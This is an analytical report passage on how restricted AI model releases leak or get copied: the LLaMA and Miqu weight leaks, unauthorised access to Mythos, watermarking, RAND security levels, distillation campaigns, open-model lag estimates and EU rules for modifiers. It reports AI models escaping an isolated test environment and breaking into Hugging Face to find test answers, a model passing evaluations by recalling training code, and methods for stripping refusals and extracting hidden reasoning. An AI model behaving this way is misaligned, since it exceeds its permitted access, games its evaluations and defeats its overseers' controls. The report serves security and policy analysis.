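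The senators complained that Meta had done little to make LLaMA refuse harmful requests. LLaMA wrote a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, a request ChatGPT declined. Anyone who downloaded the leaked model therefore did not need to remove safeguards to get such responses. The only protection was Meta's choice of recipients. As with the vetted programmes described earlier, each new recipient raised the chance of a failure, and here one was enough to make the weights public. The senators asked whether Meta had considered offering LLaMA through an API or a restricted environment on its own servers instead.

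### Miqu and the customer's copy

On 28 January 2024 a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. Within days Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, confirmed that the model was his company's. VentureBeat quoted him as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had trained the model from Meta's Llama 2 so that the company could quickly start working with a few selected customers.

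The Miqu leak is the closest precedent for releasing the chemistry assistant to a drug firm. Mistral adapted an existing model and gave the weights to a customer, and someone at the customer published them. But Miqu was still a general language model, so the case doesn't show whether narrowing it would have limited the damage. The restriction may also have been fairly loose, since Mensch said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly".

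The leaked version was quantised, meaning Mistral had stored each weight with fewer digits so that the model needed less memory and could run on cheaper computers. Users soon converted the files into an ordinary format, which can't restore the lost digits but makes further fine-tuning easier. Quantisation gives hardly any protection. The Decoder reports that even in its reduced form, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, in most early tests.

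Mistral doesn't seem to have tried to get the files removed. Mensch apparently commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still there when VentureBeat published its report. In the *Might consider attribution* discussion on Hugging Face, one user called the leak good publicity for Mistral, while another called the model stolen and warned that an early version might have unknown flaws.

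Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old and the company had better ones. The company selling the chemistry assistant would be in a worse position if virology knowledge had only been suppressed in the assistant's weights, not removed, because under the earlier cost model a customer leaking the weights would have the same effect as the company publishing them.

### Tracing a leaked copy

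Mensch also said that the leaked model carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a developer recognise its model or a particular copy. He did not explain how it worked or say whether Mistral had used it to find the customer. According to Analytics India Magazine, the LLaMA leaker mistakenly left in the files a unique identifier that Meta used to trace leaks, but Meta had taken no visible action after several days.

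In a simple invented scheme for tracing leaks, the chemistry company could choose 20 groups of weights and shift each group very slightly up or down in each customer's copy. This gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns. If the company assigns them at random to 200 customers, the chance that any of the other 199 has the same pattern as the leaker is about 0.02%. When a copy appears online, the company compares it with the original model and looks up which customer received that pattern.

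The shifts that mark each customer's copy have to survive changes to the file. If quantisation rounds weights to one decimal place, 0.512 and 0.514 both become 0.5 and the difference is lost. Larger shifts survive better but may make the model less accurate. Two customers could also compare their copies, find the groups of weights that differ and alter them. A model distilled into new weights would not carry this kind of mark.

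Even a perfect watermark match shows only which customer's copy a leaked model came from, not whether an employee leaked it or a criminal stole it. It also can't bring back copies that others have downloaded. Watermarks are therefore mainly useful for deterring careless customers and enforcing contracts. They would do little to deter a thief who keeps the model private, because the company would never have a leaked file to examine.

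### Claude Mythos Preview and the contractor

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a cyber model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, members of a private Discord channel gained unauthorised access to it. They used the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor, along with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI startup, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. No one has reported that they obtained the model's weights.

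The channel was for people who gathered information about unreleased AI models. The Next Web reports that the group had used Mythos regularly and proved it to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) dates the first access to earlier in April, so the group had the model for at most about three weeks before Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. Its members reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source also said that the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

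Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment, and had no evidence that the access extended further or affected its core systems. The claim that the group involved meant no harm is less well established, because it seems to come from people close to the group. Anthropic could check that claim against its logs if it had kept them.

The contractor's access bypassed Anthropic's vetting of its customers. Carefully reviewing companies such as Apple and Cisco doesn't help if someone at a supplier can give friends access to the same model. Hardware keys might not have helped either, since a legitimate user can log in with a key and then let others use the session. Monitoring was more likely to work, but using a restricted cyber model to build websites may look like ordinary testing. Anthropic could at least end the access once it knew about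 it, which Meta and Mistral could not do with downloaded weights.

### Models that reached outside systems during tests

The case for releasing only a narrow version depends on the general model staying in a controlled setting. In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had reached computer systems belonging to others. The models had acted outside the controlled setting even though nobody had stolen them and their weights had stayed in place.

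OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. OpenAI was measuring their cyber skills and had reduced their refusals for the test. The test environment was meant to be highly isolated, with a single narrow route for installing software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that route, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

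Hugging Face reported the breach first, warning that an intruder had exposed internal data and user credentials. Several days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, then promised stricter controls on testing. Hugging Face's investigation ran into the same problem that security researchers had complained about with Daybreak Blue. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the company's analysis as an attack, so it used open-weight models instead.

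The incident complicates the advice to test models with their safeguards removed, because such a test can be one of the most dangerous moments in a model's development. The chemistry company would need strong isolation for such a test even if it never planned to release the general model. A virology test that consists only of questions would be less risky than one that lets the model run programs.

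A flaw that lets a model act outside its environment would not necessarily allow its weights to be taken out, since they are a very large file. But OpenAI wrongly believed the environment was isolated, and a thief might find a similar flaw that allows access from outside.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, proposes a five-level scale for how well developers protect weights. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should withstand, and each level includes the measures of those below it. For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal or copy weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins.

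| Level | Attackers it should usually withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, a programme against insider threats |
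| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted even during use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage, security equivalent to that for top-secret material |

All three leaks seem to fall within the lowest three of RAND's security levels, and none required the skills of a state. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Protecting Miqu would have required something like SL3 at both Mistral and its customer, because an employee of the customer leaked the model. SL3 also calls for suppliers to be as secure as the developer, which is relevant to Mythos. Meta's security hardly mattered for LLaMA once the company had sent the weights to outsiders.

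RAND warns that strong security in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. If a developer guards its main servers perfectly but keeps a less secure copy of the model elsewhere, a thief can take that copy. Every customer who hosts the chemistry assistant adds another such copy.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, which others considered impractical or unnecessary.

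Another dispute was about limiting how fast data can leave the system. Some experts thought this would be very effective at little cost, and others thought it would be both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The time needed to copy a file is

time = 8 × size in bytes / outgoing bits per second.

Suppose copying is limited to 10 million bits a second. A general model of one terabyte would take about nine days to copy, which gives the security team a chance to notice. A chemistry assistant with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, would take about three hours, and the separate 0.7-gigabyte virology module described earlier would take just over nine minutes. Speed limits therefore protect a large general model much better than the small specialised products made from it.

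### Where developers place themselves

Developers have adopted parts of RAND's scale, but their published commitments are hard to compare. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version of Google's safety policy, reports that Google now aims for "Security Level 2+" against misuse risks. This level is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The target sounds close to SL3, but it isn't clear from the name whether Google uses all the measures in RAND's SL3 benchmark.

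Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company accept weaker security than the framework recommends if, for example, other developers protect similar models to the same level. This is partly reasonable, since attackers may find it easier to take a similar model from another company's servers. But if every developer used the same test, none would have a reason to improve its security first.

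Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company introduced the protections for Level 3 of its own safety scale with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers covered by the level's security standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

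That change may matter for outside attackers too, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account can do whatever the employee can. RAND likewise says that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from people posing as them. Anthropic has since moved back towards covering insiders. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the 2026 policy, says that security must now protect against them. It also says that the policy's recommendations for the industry name RAND's SL4, though this does not imply that Anthropic has reached that level.

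RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements, with contributions from security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. It is meant to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. It keeps the most important models on a network with no outside connection. It also treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but includes no measures specifically against this.

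This design suits a company that uses its general model only to make narrower products. The general model could stay on the isolated network while a product such as a chemistry assistant served customers from separate machines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn money by serving their general models over the internet, which makes isolation much harder. RAND doubted that the products and methods then available could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Narrow release could make the general model easier to protect if the company keeps it offline.

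Even if the weights were protected, the knowledge needed to build a similar model could still leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the techniques behind AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation. In the cost model, leaked techniques would make it cheaper to train a model from scratch, although the attacker would still have to pay for computing and data.

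### Thefts that stay secret

No theft or leak of a restricted model's weights in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been publicly confirmed, though a thorough search might find one. This is only weak evidence that developers' security works. Copying the weights leaves the original files in place, so a developer may not notice a theft or leak, and one that does may choose not to disclose it.

Suppose each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public, a figure chosen only for illustration. If five had occurred independently, the chance of hearing about none of them would be

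0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, so a theft in 2025 might not be discovered until much later.

The known cases are also unusual. The LLaMA and Miqu leakers published the files, and the Discord group demonstrated its access to a journalist. A spy or criminal would have strong reason to keep such access secret. The reported uses, such as dating profiles and simple websites, may therefore be much less harmful than unreported ones.

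Misuse is also easier to detect on a hosted model than on a leaked one. According to CBS News, Anthropic revealed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned the accounts. Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. Meta could not see what people did with LLaMA on their own computers.

Even a complete list of leaks would not be enough to estimate how likely a restricted release is to leak, because that also requires the number of restricted copies that never leaked. US senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved to access LLaMA. One leak among 50 recipients would suggest a much higher risk per recipient than one among 5,000.

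## Measurements of copying through outputs and of open rivals

Someone can get a restricted model's abilities without stealing its weights, either by training another model on its answers or by waiting until an open-weight model is as good. These are two of the four routes in the earlier cost model. Outsiders know more about them than about theft, because large-scale copying leaves a record in the developer's logs and anyone can test an open-weight model.

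### What a copy learns from answers

In distillation, the student model learns to predict the teacher's answers. For a question *x* with an answer made of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the training minimises

*L* = −Σ_*t* log *q*(*y_t* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_{*t*−1}),

where *q* is the probability the student gives to each token, given the question and the tokens before it. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the error. Once training has raised the probability to 80%, it adds only 0.2.

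A developer that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to the words it didn't choose. If the teacher gave "aspirin" 70% and "ibuprofen" 25%, the student learns that the second answer was also plausible. An outsider usually sees only "aspirin", so its student needs more answers to learn the same thing.

Skills that appear in almost every answer pass over well, such as writing code or breaking a task into steps. Rare facts pass over badly, because the student learns them only if somebody asks the right question. Suppose a teacher knows *N* separate facts and each question brings out one of them at random. After *k* questions, the expected share of facts that have come up is

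1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*k*.

If 100,000 questions each reveal one fact chosen at random from a million, together they cover about 9.5% of the facts. The same number of programming questions would give the student model 100,000 examples of good code. Real copiers choose their questions, so they can cover a much larger share of a subject they care about.

A student model mostly does not learn knowledge that is absent from the teacher's outputs, which is why distillation after unlearning works. Refusals may not transfer either. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A student may also already have dangerous knowledge. Kaunismaa and colleagues (2026) found that open-weight models can regain some harmful skill when trained on a safeguarded model's harmless answers.

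A student model can learn from a teacher model without imitating its sentences. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. In training that uses such grades, the student writes its own answers and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that score well. Other developers can have the teacher write thousands of practice tasks. A developer that checks only for customers saving long answers from its model could miss both uses.

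### Why developers hide the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some developers show customers only the answer or a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the hidden text "protected reasoning" and explains that extracting it can help others reproduce the model's abilities.

The teacher model's working is valuable because it shows the student model how the teacher reached its answer. Suppose a chemistry problem takes six steps, with three plausible choices at each, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible paths. Several wrong paths may lead to the same final answer as the right one, and a student that learns one of them from the answer alone will fail on the next problem. The full working shows the right choice at all six steps, and perhaps also a wrong turn that the teacher corrected.

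Hiding a model's reasoning makes copying more expensive but doesn't prevent it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to explain, step by step, the reasoning behind completed answers. Such an explanation may differ from the original reasoning but still be useful for training another model. Hiding the reasoning also makes the assistant less useful to honest customers, such as a medicinal chemist who wants to know why it rejected a compound.

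### The campaigns that developers have reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision |
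| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

The accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would have done little to stop the copying. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. Banning accounts didn't end the copying either. The companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

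CyberScoop reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, in which 25,000 accounts had 28.8 million interactions in six weeks, or about eight interactions a second.

OpenAI's account, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which began in the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests using one technique, from more than 4,000 users, on 24 and 25 July, and eventually found over 15,000 users with similar prompts. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It wasn't sure that all these users belonged to one group, and linked only a core group to Moonshot.

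This was far smaller than the campaigns against Claude, at about four requests per user during the peak. But each successful request could yield a full record of reasoning, so a copier might need far fewer of them. The timing is harder to reconcile with the suggestion that OpenAI's models helped to train Kimi K3, because Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the peak. Requests made before the launch might have contributed to K3 at a late stage, but later ones could only have helped an update or another model.

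### How far to trust the accusations

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. It says it has high confidence in its attributions, which rest on internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, what other companies saw. Some request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is specific enough to take seriously, but outsiders can't inspect the logs. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

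Some support also comes from three US agencies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* describes an advisory in which they named six companies and dated DeepSeek's activity to at least late 2024. The agencies also reported that the companies tried to find out whether developers had altered their models' behaviour to hinder copying. However, the US government has its own stake in the rivalry with China, and the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' evidence.

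None of the accused companies seems to have answered the figures in detail. Moonshot hadn't responded to a request for comment when CyberScoop published its July report. A research centre at China's Fudan University (2026) replied in May that distillation is a widely accepted industry technique, and objected to American companies treating it as theft. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate, and distils its own models, so the dispute is about permission and the false accounts.

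Even if every accusation is correct, the traffic counts don't measure how much ability was transferred. Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Testing that claim would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the accused companies could do. Their own research, published methods and skilled staff could also explain much of the progress.

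### How researchers measure the lag

The time open-weight developers take to catch up, by whatever means, limits how long a restriction can be useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, with an average gap of 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

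Three models from Epoch's data show how the calculation works.

| Model | Weights | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |

If these were the only models, Kimi K2.6 would have overtaken GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini came out on 18 November, so the last day on which no closed model was better than Kimi was 17 November, and the lag on 20 April was five months. The lag would grow by a day every day until a better open model appeared. Epoch averages the daily lag from 1 January to 28 May.

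The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. This threshold is lenient, and if Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simpler method for cyber skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open model with a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates. The measured lag depends heavily on which closed model is chosen. In the example above, GPT-5 has the score closest to Kimi's, and counting from GPT-5's release would give a lag of more than eight months instead of five.

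AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of a model released seven months before it that wasn't among the best closed models of its time. AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks, although AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

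CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. It found the model's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another general index and found that GLM-5.2 lagged 3.4 months behind the first closed model to score at least as high.

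Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two longer estimates that Epoch has published since. The more relevant one, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, appeared in October and covers Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
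| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability and cyber | 6 and 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The table doesn't show a trend, because the tests and methods differ. AISI had earlier used the same method to measure the cyber lag for models from January to September 2025 and found it was 6 to 10 months, so by that measure the lag had narrowed. But AISI cautioned that this didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If Epoch counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, its estimate puts the model at the level of January or February, before that jump.

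None of these estimates covers virology, and AISI says its cyber results can't be extended to other abilities. The company with the chemistry assistant would have to measure that lag itself.

### Why equal scores may not mean equal ability

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch thinks open-weight developers may do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't practise on, and found that the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the same factor applied to Epoch's estimate of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months. Some of the difference between public and private results may arise because the companies that host open models for private tests configure them badly, which can lower their scores.

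A model can also pass a test by recalling material from its training data. Irregular, the security company that tested OpenAI's cyber models, examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that recalled code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. The model could compare the altered program with the original it had seen in training, which wouldn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so recall inflates the scores of both open and closed models and may not change the lag between them much.

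Epoch's comparison may also leave out the best closed models, because Epoch can score only models with enough public results and developers sometimes withhold their most capable ones. When they do, open models lag further behind the best closed models than Epoch's estimate shows.

Open models are more dangerous than the lag suggests for other reasons too. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them, but an attacker might. They are also cheap to run. AISI's longest network test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. And an open model can be good enough to break into a hospital's computers without being as good as a closed one.

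### GLM-5.3 and the case for open weights

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. Z.ai thus used vetted access as a short delay, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic use it for as long as they offer a model.

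Kumari (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Anthropic's warning that GLM-5.3 had crossed an important threshold. In a test of attacks on part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Four months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model that did about as well on this test.

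Other tests of GLM-5.3 produced different results. By Z.ai's own figures, it beat the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, which would mean no lag. On Epoch's broader cyber index, it is more than half a year behind. The Chrome result is therefore good evidence that an open model caught up with Mythos Preview in one kind of work, but only weak evidence that it did so in general.

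Anthropic's researchers also found, more importantly for restricted release, that the model could still do most of its normal tasks after they weakened its refusals by altering its weights. Such alterations are common. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the name of one technique for removing refusals, although many are probably small or near-duplicates.

Two months before the warning, much of the industry had argued for open weights. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July, accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers can't recall released weights. Its signatories oppose a ban because attackers already use advanced AI, and defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and study attacks. By early August, 235 companies had signed (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Google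 and OpenAI joined late, and Anthropic didn't sign (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it.

Both sides have commercial interests, since NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Their positions are also partly compatible, because someone could reject a general ban and still think Z.ai should have withheld GLM-5.3's weights for longer. Hugging Face's reliance on open-weight models to investigate the July break-in supports the letter, but the letter doesn't establish that defenders gain more than attackers when both have the same model.

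How much defenders gain from the lag before open models catch up depends partly on how fast they can deliver repairs. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published these fixes in its code but hadn't yet sent them to users. An attacker with an open model can therefore use a published fix to build an exploit, so finding a flaw early helps only if the fix reaches users quickly. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, but the backlog of unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing suggests that they may need more than a few months.

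## What laws and licences say about reuse and further fine-tuning

Developers also use contracts to forbid copying and misuse that they can't fully prevent, and governments have begun to add rules. These restrictions mainly affect people who would lose something if they were caught breaking them, so a drug firm that licenses the chemistry assistant will probably comply, but someone who steals it won't.

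### Terms of service and use-based licences

OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. The same terms give customers ownership of that output, so OpenAI would probably have to rely on breach of contract against anyone who broke this rule. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer publishes a million saved answers and a stranger trains a model on them, OpenAI may have no claim against the stranger.

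So far, developers seem to enforce these clauses mostly by closing accounts. Anthropic did this during the distillation campaigns described earlier, but the copiers carried on through resellers. No court appears to have ruled on such a clause in a distillation case.

A developer that releases a model's weights can't cut off a user's access, so it has to put its limits in a licence. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that lists forbidden uses, including giving medical advice and interpreting medical results. Anyone who passes on BLOOM, or a model derived from it, must impose the same limits on the next user. On paper, the limits cover both fine-tuned models and models distilled from BLOOM's outputs, because the licence counts both as derived models.

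In practice, the developer may never learn of a licence breach and can do little about one. Meta's policy for its Llama models forbids military use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot from an early Llama model. Meta called this unauthorised, but it couldn't take the weights back.

The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its paperwork, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which licences qualify. A licence does not qualify if it allows only noncommercial use, like the one for the original LLaMA, or if it forbids people to pass the model on, as the licence for a restricted release would normally need to. A licence can rule out uses that pose a significant risk to public safety and still qualify, as long as the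 limits are proportionate and don't discriminate.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, roughly the company that develops it and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that present systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The Act presumes that a model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations.

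The Act doesn't say when someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider too. The European Commission (2025) considers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is

*C*_modification > *C*_original / 3,

where *C* is the computing used for training. If the modifier can't find out or estimate *C*_original, it uses 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other. For a model that really took 10²⁶ operations, this substitute makes the threshold ten times lower, so a developer can help its customers by telling them the true figure.

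A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used. But if the original model presented systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the safety duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that the guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change for modifiers among the amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026.

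Below the threshold, responsibility seems to stay with the original provider, even if it doesn't know about the modification. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, therefore advises providers to use their contracts, which can limit what customers may change and require them to report fine-tuning, allow audits and pay any fines that their breaches cause. The chemistry company could forbid drug firms to train the assistant on virus data, and require them to test it for virology knowledge after any other fine-tuning. The guidelines don't say whether several small modifications count together towards the threshold, so Orrick suggests that customers keep a running total.

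### The threshold and the cost of recovery

The amount of computing that training takes is roughly proportional to the number of weights, *N*, multiplied by the amount of text, *D*. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of weights unchanged, so

*C*_modification / *C*_original ≈ (*N* × *D*_modification) / (*N* × *D*_original) = *D*_modification / *D*_original.

If the company pretrained its general model on nine trillion tokens, a drug firm could fine-tune all the weights on almost three trillion more without becoming a provider.

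Attackers in the experiments described earlier used far less training than the EU threshold. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model recovered its ability to predict medical papers after fine-tuning on 0.01% as much text as in pretraining, about 3,300 times below the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues ended their attack at 0.055%, about 600 times below the threshold, without reporting a recovery. Shilov and colleagues' small masked model took longer to recover, but the biology text it needed, which was mixed with other articles, came to only 2.5% of its training text. Horwitz and colleagues recovered whole models without any training.

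The rule would therefore miss almost every attack in these experiments. The Commission designed it for larger modifications. An example would be a company that takes an open-weight model and continues pretraining it on trillions of tokens. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change a model so much that other companies need new documentation, and to involve enough new data to raise new copyright questions. It also thinks the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect systemic risk. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

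Elsewhere, the guidelines do distinguish abilities a model lacks from abilities that are suppressed. A provider whose model was trained using more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model doesn't present systemic risk because it is less capable than the most advanced models. Safeguards don't count towards this argument, so training the model to refuse wouldn't help. Removing only its knowledge of virology probably wouldn't help either, because the comparison covers the model's capabilities in general.

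### Adding a test of consequences

Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the amount of computing used is too crude a measure to use alone. Even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot, and some risky modifications involve no training. They propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would normally become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review found major risks from the modification. The review draws on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and ease of detection.

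For example, connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files would probably make someone a provider, but connecting it to an ordinary company archive usually would not. By the same reasoning, a customer that attached a virology library to the chemistry assistant could become a provider without changing the model's weights.

The test is less reliable when the danger comes from the model instead of the new data. A drug firm's laboratory records would look harmless in a review, but training on them could still revive suppressed virology knowledge. Finding that out would require testing the fine-tuned model. Hacker and Holweg considered a stricter rule that would treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified unless thorough tests showed that its risks hadn't materially changed. They rejected it as too burdensome for many firms, but they do want the original developer and the modifier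 each to test their own version. That would help here if the company gave its customers a suitable virology test.

Their proposal also provides less certainty than the threshold, because a firm can calculate how much computing it used, but two reviewers may disagree about whether a risk is major. The proposal relies on an analogy with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and the EU's Court of Justice might not accept that analogy.

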